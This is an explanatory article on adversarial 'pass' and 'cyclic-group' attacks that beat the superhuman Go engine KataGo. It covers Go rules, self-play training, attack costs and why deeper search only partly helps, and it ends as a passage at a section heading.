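# Cyclic-group attacks on superhuman Go engines and the limits of training on wins

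## How does a Go engine learn from wins and losses?

Go is a two-player board game, and since 2017 the strongest players have been computer programs. A modern Go engine combines a neural network with a search over future moves. It learns mainly through self-play. The engine plays games against itself, and training adjusts the network to fit the moves and results of those games. David Wu's KataGo is the strongest open-source engine.

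In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that loses to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go engine, at settings far above human strength. The program led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured it. Understanding why this mistake is so odd requires a few rules of Go and some idea of what KataGo's training rewards.

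### Stones, liberties and eyes

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a 19×19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless it is captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills an enemy group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In KataGo's published rules, as in ordinary Go usage, a group with exactly one liberty is "in atari", meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move.

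Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* states the entire game in ten short rules that a computer can apply without a referee. Under one of these rules, a player first places a stone, then removes any enemy stones with no liberties, and finally removes any of her own stones with no liberties.

Eyes follow from that order. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of points, that a group encloses. Take a group whose only remaining liberty is a one-point eye. The opponent can play into the eye. The new stone has no liberty, but neither does the group, and the group comes off first. Now give the group two separate eyes. A stone in one eye leaves the group a liberty in the other, so the group stays and the invading stone comes off. A group that has two eyes, or can certainly make them, is alive. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones still stand on the board. (There is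 also a standoff, seki, in which two opposing groups live without two eyes because whoever attacks first loses.)

Another rule, superko, bans any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without it, two players could take and retake the same stone forever.

The game ends when both players pass in turn. Each player scores one point for every stone she has on the board and one for every empty intersection that reaches only her colour. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, which Wang and colleagues set at 6.5 points so that their games could not end in a tie. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A computer using Tromp-Taylor scoring counts the board as it stands, so a player must capture a dead enemy group to remove it. KataGo's variant makes one exception by removing enemy stones from areas surrounded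 by groups that would survive even if their owner passed on every turn.

### A ring and how to judge it

In the position below, X marks a black stone, O a white stone, and the dot an empty point. We assume the white stones on the outside are safe.

```
  O O O O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O . X O
O X X X X X X X O
  O O O O O O O
```

The sixteen black stones form a cyclic group, which loops around enemy stones and connects back to itself. The dot is the only liberty for both this group and the four white stones inside it, so the player whose turn it is can capture the other's stones by playing there. If Black captures the four white stones, they leave four empty points in a row. That is enough for two eyes, because if White takes one of the two middle points, Black takes the other. If White plays on the dot first, Black loses all sixteen stones.

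A few moves earlier, when three of the outer white stones were still missing, the ring had four liberties and the white stones inside had one. Black could ignore two of White's moves on the outside but had to answer the third by capturing the stones inside. Human players routinely count this way. They check whether a group has two eyes or can connect to a living group and, if not, whether it can capture something before it runs out of liberties. They can check these things in the same way whether or not the stones form a loop.

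The rings in the attacks on KataGo are bigger and messier than this one, but not much harder for a person to handle. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an amateur can defend against its attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. Wang and colleagues studied one lost game in detail and thought that even someone with a few months of experience might have found the saving move. But such rings are very rare in normal play.

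### The training loop

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write down good rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned at first from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play instead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues generalised this method into AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero starts from random play and is given only the rules. KataGo uses the same method with many refinements, most of which Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

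Training begins with a network whose parameters are random, so its outputs are useless at first. The network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, meant to reflect how good the move is, and the value head estimates the chance of winning.

Before each move, the engine improves on these raw outputs with a tree search. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and each step of this growth counts as one visit. A visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each branching it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

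$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions explored so far beneath that move, from the perspective of the player choosing. $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $N(c)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of visits to it and the alternative moves. When the search reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it adds the position, gets the value head's estimate of it, and updates the averages along the path back to the root. Once the search has used all its visits, the engine chooses a move based on the visit counts, normally the most visited one.

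An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the search has made 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, and scores about 0.67. Move B has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.01 and one visit, and scores about 0.61. The search therefore visits A next. If the averages stay the same and A continues to receive four of every five visits, B does not get its second visit until the search has made nearly 300. The search can overrule the network, but it relies on the network both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to.

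When the game is over, the program scores the board by the rules and gets a result $z$: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Training then nudges the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss, which in AlphaZero is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the value head's estimate $v$ and the actual result. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The last term keeps the parameters small. KataGo uses a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one for the error on the result, but the structure is the same. The policy head learns to guess in one step what the search needed hundreds of visits to work out. The next games start from that better guess, so the search can reach further ahead, and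 the cycle repeats.

The value head is harder to train because each game provides only one result, a win or a loss. Wu eased this by searching fully on a quarter of the turns, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, and playing the rest quickly with 100 to 200. Only the fully searched turns go into the training data, but games finish sooner, so there are more results to learn from. For variety, the engine also mixes 25% random noise into the policy probabilities for the current move. This makes it try moves it would otherwise neglect, though it still tests them only against its own replies.

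Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later continued the training on their own machines. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked came out in mid-2022, by which time the total had reached about 57 million games. They estimate that the training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100. Tseng and colleagues put the figure for the same network at 21,681 GPU-days, so an attack's compute as a percentage of KataGo's training compute depends a little on which total is used.

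### What exactly the engine gets rewarded for

The reward in this loop is unambiguous. A short program determines the winner from the final board, and the same board always gives the same result. The reward doesn't depend on human ratings of moves or positions, or on a model trained to predict such ratings. It also directly measures what the designers wanted, which was for the engine to win at Go.

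KataGo, however, does not learn from wins and losses alone. Its network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, the final score and the final owner of every point on the board. Wu added the ownership target because it helps locate mistakes. If an engine loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was to blame, but the final ownership of each point does. In shorter test runs, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets. All the extra targets come from the finished board or from the search, so they add detail to the training signal without adding human judgement.

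The hand-made inputs give the network some human knowledge of the game. They flag stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that an opponent can capture through a ladder (an unbroken chain of atari threats), and areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. They don't flag stones with four or more liberties, so the network has to learn to estimate how far a big group is from capture.

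KataGo also departs from the bare loop in its goal and its starting positions. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, posting as lightvector, described KataGo's objective as a win/loss term plus a score term, so the margin also counts. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's official training starts 14% of self-play games from custom positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play, which helps the engine with tricky openings and with the analysis of human games. If anything, KataGo got more help than the bare loop provides, which makes it harder to attribute a gross blunder to too little feedback.

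### How strong is it?

An engine's strength depends on how many visits it gets per move. Both research teams measure strength in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. They use the goratings.org scale, on which the top human was rated 3845 when Wang and colleagues wrote and the highest human rating on record was 3877 in May 2024. The estimates below for 64 and 4,096 visits are based on Tseng and colleagues, and the others on Wang and colleagues.

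| Visits per move | KataGo network | Estimated Elo | Against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2022 | 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 2022 | 3063 | in the world's top 500 |
| 64 | December 2023 | 3951 | just above the human record |
| 128 | 2022 | not given | superhuman beyond this point |
| 512 | 2022 | 4500 | over 600 points above the top player |
| 4,096 | 2022 | about 5124 | far above any human |
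| 10 million | 2022 | not given | further still |

The two papers put the threshold for superhuman play at different numbers of visits, 128 and 64. Most of the difference probably comes from the networks, since the lower figure is for a later and stronger one. The estimates are also not independent, because the 2024 paper reuses the earlier paper's figure of 2738 for the 2022 network without search and measures upwards from it.

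That reference point is somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues derived it through a chain of comparisons starting with another engine, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, but acknowledge that 20 wins do not quite establish this. In the same paper, they also describe KataGo without search as competitive with top professionals, which is hard to reconcile with a rating some 1,100 points below the top player's. But an error of a few hundred points would matter only where KataGo's rating is close to the best human's. At 4,096 visits, the margin is well over 1,000 points. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

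The rating scale assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by a predictable margin. The ratings come from games between players who were all trying to play well, so they do not measure how KataGo fares against someone who plays badly on purpose.

There were decent reasons to think this would not matter. Tseng and colleagues call Go a favourable setting for robustness because an opponent can only place a legal stone or pass, and because the game is zero-sum, so an engine need not give up ordinary strength to become harder to exploit. Self-play also seems to help. The engine trains against an opponent that exploits its mistakes, so any weakness that is easy to find should make it lose games until training removes it. Idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If real engines come close to that ideal, the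 only reliable way to beat KataGo is to become better at Go than KataGo, which would take similar resources.

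## How was the weakness found?

Researchers had some reason to doubt that argument before anyone attacked KataGo, because it had already failed for simpler agents that learned by self-play.

### Earlier attacks on self-play agents

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that another team had trained in pairs by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues left the runner's network unchanged and trained a new blocker against that runner alone. The new blocker drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up, and it wins 86% of the time after less than 3% as much training as the runner had.

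To find out why, they held constant the part of the runner's input that shows its opponent's position. The original blocker then won more often, 78% of the time, as one would expect against a runner that can't see it. But the runner now beat the blocker on the ground in 99% of games. So that blocker had been winning because its pose produced inputs that led the runner's network to choose bad movements, not because it was physically in the way. A strange opponent was not enough by itself, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games. Further training against the new blocker fixed this particular problem, but when the team repeated the attack, they found another blocker that beat the retrained runner.

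The attack is easier than it sounds because the runner never changes. In a state $s$ the attacker chooses an action $a_\alpha$, the victim's fixed policy $\pi_\nu$ supplies an action $a_\nu$, and the rules of the game $T$ determine what comes next:

$$s' \sim T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Because $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. This turns the two-player game into a one-player learning problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle.

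These robots may have been vulnerable simply because they played worse than humans would. Timbers, Bard and colleagues tested stronger agents in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They wanted to estimate how badly a fixed player could do against the best possible opponent, so they trained a program to approximate that opponent. Their method also used a tree search. The program won 90% of its Go games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica did not search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

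That replica is hard to judge because it is proprietary and has no public record against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three different chains of comparison. The lowest estimate put it at the level of a top-300 human player, and the highest put it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. That left open whether the same could happen to a clearly superhuman engine.

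Wang and colleagues' project began when Michael Dennis, one of the team, constructed a board position in which Black can always win by immediately connecting any two of its groups that White plays between. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. The position would never come up in a real game, but the losses suggested that KataGo made mistakes that could be found. It was harder to reach such a mistake from an empty board, against an opponent free to play elsewhere.

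### What the attacker could do

Under the threat model, the adversary plays an ordinary game and can only place legal stones or pass. Around the same time, Lan and colleagues made KataGo misplay at fewer than 50 visits by adding two moves to a position. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

The victim is frozen, so it doesn't learn from its losses, and the same is true of most programs after release. The attacker can run the victim's network on any board and read its outputs, but cannot see the weights (the network's learned parameters) or calculate how the outputs depend on them. The team call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so these limits made the attack harder than it needed to be.

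They also needed to rule out the uninteresting possibility that the adversary beat KataGo simply by being a better Go engine, trained for longer or allowed to search more deeply. So they recorded the compute the adversary used in training and in play, and looked for a loop in which the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beat human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. An adversary that was simply very good at Go would not lose to amateurs.

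### Training against one opponent

In self-play, an engine learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues replaced one side with the frozen KataGo and trained the adversary only on its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They call this victim-play. The rest of the training loop is much like KataGo's own.

The tree search needed more adjustment. KataGo's search uses its own network to choose moves for both players, which makes sense if the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did the same would prepare for its own replies instead of KataGo's. Adversarial tree search therefore uses the adversary's network to guide the search on the adversary's turns, with the usual formula, and KataGo's network to choose the moves on KataGo's turns. The averages and visit counts leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended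 there.

The team tried three versions, which differ in how faithfully they reproduce the victim:

- The sampling version (A-MCTS-S) draws each of the victim's moves at random from its policy head's probabilities. This is a close model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates a KataGo that searches.
- A-MCTS-S++ corrects a small inaccuracy. For the move it is about to play, KataGo runs the network on several rotated and mirrored copies of the board and averages the results. Copying this makes simulating the victim up to eight times as expensive.
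- The recursive version (A-MCTS-R) runs the victim's entire search at every victim turn in the tree. It is the most faithful of the three and can be extremely slow. An adversary using 600 visits against a KataGo using 4,096 would need roughly 2.5 million simulated victim visits to choose one move.

The team trained with the sampling version, which needed less compute, and used the recursive version mainly to test how much a better model of the victim would help.

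The adversary's network started from random parameters. The threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and the team also thought that a random start would encourage the adversary to search for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just become a stronger Go player. The network was also small, with one evaluation taking about 1/48 of the computation that the strongest KataGo network needs.

A random network loses nearly every game to a good engine, and it can learn almost nothing from the results if they are all losses. KataGo's extra training targets helped because, even in a lost game, the adversary's network could learn to predict the final score and who would own each point.

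The other remedy was a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The adversary started against an old checkpoint and moved on to a later one when it won more than half of its games. In the first run, the curriculum used six checkpoints, all playing without search, ranging from one about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the strongest network then available with a reliable rating.

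### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo.

The adversary played terribly, settling in one corner and letting KataGo take almost everything else. It scattered a few stones in KataGo's area, where any experienced player would call them dead. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed, and the adversary passed too, ending the game. The program then scored the board as it stood.

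An invented 7×7 board shows why this matters. X is Black, the adversary, and O is White.

```
. . . O X . .
. . . O X . .
. . . O X . .
. X . O X . .
. . . O X . .
. . . O X . .
. . . O X . .
```

Two human players would agree that the lone black stone on the left is dead and remove it, giving White four columns and 28 points against Black's 21. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stone stays on the board. The 20 empty points around it therefore connect to stones of both colours and count for neither player. White scores only the seven stones in its wall, while Black scores 22 points: seven stones in its wall, the lone stone and the 14 empty points on the right. White could have captured the lone stone in four moves without losing any points, but passed instead.

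KataGo's exception for areas that are safe even if their owner always passes doesn't help White here, because if White always passed, Black could eventually fill in the whole left side and capture the wall. The attack relies on groups that are safe only if their owner answers threats.

Some people attributed KataGo's losses to its settings for games against humans, which encourage it to pass once the outcome is clear. Under human rules, it would have won these games. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off. KataGo's training also varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as an input. No ruleset was more common in training than the one used in these matches, though Wu estimated that it made up only a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% if one includes rulesets with differences that don't matter here.

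The value head's estimates support Wang and colleagues. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last stone in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, the value head predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The value head is supposed to predict the result under the rules it is given, so this was a wrong prediction, not a matter of etiquette. The prediction was not too hard for a network, since the adversary's much smaller one estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games.

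The pass attack exposed a real but narrow error in play. The network did not reliably apply a scoring rule from its training. The attack does not show whether KataGo can tell a living group from a dead one, because KataGo was right that the stray stones were dead in the ordinary sense.

A little search also removed most of the problem. Without search, one older KataGo network lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed whenever that would win. When KataGo used 8 visits, the trained adversary won 15% of its games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive search, which anticipates KataGo's replies better. When KataGo used 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with the recursive search, and at 32 or more it could no longer exploit KataGo.

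### Closing the loophole

The team then wrote a patch by hand to stop KataGo from passing until it has no legal moves left outside territory that would be safe even if it always passed. At that point, passing can no longer change the outcome. They write on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that they did this to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack.

The patch stopped the pass attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched engine. The patch only slightly weakened KataGo's normal play, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits.

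The patch made KataGo keep playing long after a game was decided, which is tiresome for a human opponent. It also created a weakness in seki, a standoff in which whoever attacks first loses. When the only other moves left are in the seki, a player should pass, but the patched engine couldn't. In a side experiment, the team started an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random parameters, and it learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched engine consistently but lost to the ordinary one, so the weakness came from the patch.

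### From passing to rings

For the main run against the patched engine, the team restarted the adversary from random parameters and built a longer curriculum. The curriculum began with a very early, small KataGo network and went through eleven checkpoints without search. It then kept the strongest network and roughly doubled its visits at each step, up to 131,072. Once the victim began to search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

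For a while the adversary made little progress against the stronger networks, and the team considered cancelling the run. They let it continue, partly because some GPUs in their cluster were idle, and a few days later the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

An expert player on the team later reviewed sampled games from the whole run and found that the change was more gradual than this account suggests. Wang and colleagues measure progress in training steps, each a small update to the adversary's network. Early on, the adversary occasionally won by capturing something KataGo had misjudged, but the expert saw no pattern in these wins. By about 220 million steps, probably the time of the jump, it was consistently beating the strongest patched network playing without search.

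The adversary won by giving up most of the board. KataGo would build one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by single opposing stones that it could have captured at any moment. Often KataGo then filled one of the group's last two liberties to make a connection secure, and lost the whole group on the next move. The group was sometimes a ring, but usually not. Tseng and colleagues, who later reused an adversary from this stage, classify its attack as non-cyclic.

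Oddly, a weak early KataGo network began to do better against the adversary at this stage. Like human beginners, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save the group. The expert saw no sign that the network had detected the danger.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. Until nearly 500 million steps, it still struggled against victims that used search. By then it had learned to build traps in which KataGo made its losing move more moves before the capture. The final version, trained for 545 million steps, won over 95% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits, and slightly more against the unpatched one.

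The team did not steer the training towards rings, and learned that Go engines had trouble with them only after training the adversary. As far as they could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and amateurs had been practising with KataGo since 2019. The patch also helped the discovery, because in the first run passing worked so well and so early that training did not push the adversary towards any other strategy. The first version of the paper reported only the pass attack, and the second added the cyclic attack.

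### How much did it cost?

The final cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, roughly 109 times as many as the pass adversary. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%, and the team put it at 8% in an early post.

| Published share | Attack (GPU-days) | KataGo (GPU-days) | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2,223 | 15,881 | 14.0% |
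| 10% | 2,223 | 21,681 | 10.3% |
| 8% | 1,206 | 15,881 | 7.6% |

The 8% figure is for an earlier checkpoint of the adversary, which already won 94% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. The difference between 14% and 10% comes from the estimate of KataGo's training compute. KataGo's developers had documented the compute for an earlier stage of training on private hardware, 6,730 GPU-days, but not for the volunteers' later work. Wang and colleagues multiplied the documented figure by about 2.36, the ratio of the total training data to the data from that stage. They call the result a lower bound because the volunteers' games used only large networks and deeper searches.

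Tseng and colleagues tried to account for this. They started with the compute needed to generate data in the part of the private run that used large networks, and added 25% for the extra search. Their figure of 10% is still rough, but it is probably the better estimate for the final adversary.

All three percentages cover only the training of the adversary in question. They exclude the pass adversary, the seki experiment and anything else the team tried, so finding the weakness took more compute than training the final attacker.

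Most of the compute went into overcoming KataGo's search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the first version able to beat the strongest network without search took only 164 GPU-days to train. After that, games required more and more compute, because the attacker also had to run the victim's search. The final adversary had played about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo.

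## How does the cyclic attack beat an engine that searches ahead?

One published game shows the whole attack. KataGo played Black with the patch against early passing and 1,600 visits per move, well into the superhuman range. The adversary had trained for 498 million steps, slightly fewer than the final version. It played White with 600 visits and won by 83.5 points after 298 moves. Kellin Pelrine, a team member with the high amateur rank of 6 dan, analysed the game, and the full record is on the project's page *Game analysis*.

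### One game from start to finish

The adversary played poor moves from the beginning, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. The estimate was reasonable, since a strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary started a small group that experienced players would normally call dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let KataGo take the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this made the later stages easier, because KataGo tends to ignore several moves in a row in an area where it is already strong.

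At move 74 the adversary began to use its dead stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones in the top left grew into a ring around the small white group, with no link to Black's other stones, while the adversary surrounded the ring from outside.

KataGo made its fatal mistake at move 189. A straightforward move would have saved the ring and let it go on to win by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer be saved. One sentence in the paper gives move 189 to the adversary, but KataGo was Black, which plays the odd-numbered moves, and the paper's diagram shows the move as KataGo's error. The ring still lacked one stone at this point, so a group apparently doesn't have to form a closed loop to cause the problem. Play continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo couldn't make up for losing so many stones.

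### The engine's estimates during the game

In the games that KataGo lost to the adversary, it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, when it was too late to prevent it. Human experts also blunder, but they usually notice soon afterwards.

Wang and colleagues measured the error in KataGo's win estimates with a cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the engine gave to the result that occurred. An estimate of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and an estimate of 99% for the player who went on to lose gives 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's loss was high for most of the game and fell close to its level in ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. By then the adversary had probably captured the ring in most games, since play often continues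 long after the capture.

In some games the estimate swung back and forth first. *Game analysis* describes one in which KataGo, playing White with 4,096 visits, faced the final adversary. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was 91% at move 248 and less than 1% at its next turn. By move 254 it was above 99% again. It fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move and eventually won by 140.5 points.

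These swings came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and must play elsewhere before taking it back. I think the search found the capture on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's estimates for the same game changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

### How often the attack works

The table gives the final adversary's results against the 2022 KataGo network. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

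| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | ordinary | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | ordinary | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against the patched version, and the patch had introduced a weakness involving seki. The adversary's results against the ordinary version show that the patch did not also introduce this weakness.

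The last two rows are less precise because each covers only 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from about 58% to 84% at ten million. This overlap is too large to show that ten million visits protect KataGo better than one million, but both win rates are clearly below the rate at 4,096. The ten-million-visit engine also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel so that games would finish in a reasonable time. This tends to weaken play for a given number of visits, so the 72% may slightly overstate the attack's success. Still, KataGo searched nearly 17,000 times as many positions per move as its opponent, and about a hundred times as many as ELF OpenGo did when it beat the professionals.

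The games are rarely close. The project's page *Cyclic attack* shows eight sample games against an engine using ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up so much of the board that the result depends on one capture. The attack also needs a large enough board. On boards smaller than 12×12, the adversary formed no rings and won no games against KataGo with 8,192 visits.

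### Why more search helps only partly

With unlimited search, KataGo would follow every line to the end of the game and never make a mistake. A practical search covers only a tiny fraction of those lines and relies on the network to choose and score them, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues explain in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). If the policy head gives the capturing moves a low probability, the search rarely visits them. If a line stops before the capture, the value head still scores the position as a near-certain win.

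The longer a capture takes, the less likely a search is to find it. When all the moves have about the same estimated value, the search formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. In a hypothetical seven-move capture, the attacker plays four moves, each with a probability of 10%, and KataGo plays three replies, each with a probability of 50%. Only about one visit in 80,000 will follow that line to the capture. With one more move for each player, the figure is one in 1.6 million. A real search starts to favor the line only after it has found the capture, when the lower estimates draw more visits there.

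Other engines have shown each of these failures. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero, which also combines a policy head with a tree search, missed a forced checkmate after exploring more than a million positions. Its policy head had not pointed the search towards the winning moves. In Go, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports a problem in which a player must let the opponent capture some stones to capture others in return. The network's value estimates were badly wrong at key points, which seems to have made the problem hard for search-based programs.

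The falling win rates in the table do not by themselves prove that deeper search helps KataGo judge rings. The adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to someone who hates mushrooms being less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

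To separate these explanations, the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each, Pelrine picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team ran the search again with more visits. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. Deeper search therefore improves its judgement, at least in positions from games against this earlier adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

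The final adversary had trained against deeper searches and set longer traps. The team sampled 25 of the earlier version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 of the final version's wins at ten million. On average, the gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The gap was only three moves in six of the earlier games and at least five in all the later ones. But even a three-move trap can require a lot of search to avoid. When the team reran those six positions, KataGo solved five with 500,000 visits, but it failed the sixth with one million and needed 2.5 million to solve it.

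The hardest test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. The team gave it one billion visits in each position, and it still chose a losing move every time. This suggests that even a thousand times more search may not save the engine once it has reached such a position. The test doesn't measure how often an engine with a billion visits would get into one, because all five positions came from games in which the attack had already beaten a deep search.

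### What the adversary's own search contributes

The adversary does not win by reading further ahead than KataGo. Against the patched engine with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits. More visits did not help and may have hurt.

However, a more accurate model of KataGo would help the adversary. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits. In five of those losses, it reached a winning position, with the ring formed and trapped, but then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. The team went back to those positions and had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy head. With 10 simulated visits it found the right move in two positions, with 100 in three, and with 100,000 in all five. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

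Pelrine also studied ten games that the earlier version had lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. All of them contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring immediately or on its next turn. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. These escapes are weak evidence that KataGo recognised the danger, because most of its moves were also natural ways to finish a game with a large lead.

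### A weak player that beats a strong one

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the final adversary twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both of his games against it. The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, which is novice level. (Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve, and dan ranks begin above that.)

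Ordinary Elo ratings cannot account for this result. A player who wins 97.3% of games against an opponent should be about 620 Elo points stronger. KataGo with 4,096 visits rates about 5,124, so the adversary should rate about 5,750. That is nearly 1,900 points above the highest human rating on record, and a player that strong would essentially never lose to a novice.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary must therefore win by exploiting a weakness specific to KataGo and similarly vulnerable engines, not by playing better Go. People can exploit this weakness too, once they know about it.

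One objection is that the adversary was at a disadvantage against humans because its search predicted their replies using KataGo without search, and so prepared for moves they might never play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of humans would have changed much, because the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo, including a much weaker early one. They did not test the adversary with such a model, so this remains a prediction. But a generally superhuman player should be able to beat a novice without one.

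Strange or weak play doesn't usually beat KataGo either. The team tried several scripted strategies, including playing randomly, playing near the edge, playing in a spiral and mirroring KataGo's moves. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against the ordinary engine without search. Most of the scripted strategies' wins were due to komi. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo had at least four visits, and they almost never beat the patched engine, even when it played without search.

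In game theory, a fixed player's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, compared with the value of the game under perfect play. Nobody can calculate this exactly for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any one adversary's results give a lower bound. Two perfect players who swapped colours evenly would each win half the games. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits is 47.3 percentage points above that, out of a possible 50, so by this measure KataGo at that setting is almost as exploitable as a player can be.

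## Can people use the attack, and are the engines still superhuman?

Kellin Pelrine, the team member who analysed the adversary's games, found that a person can use the attack too. The program that beats KataGo runs KataGo's own network to predict each reply, and it learned from about a million games against KataGo. A person at the board has neither advantage, so the attack does not depend on them.

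### Pelrine's games

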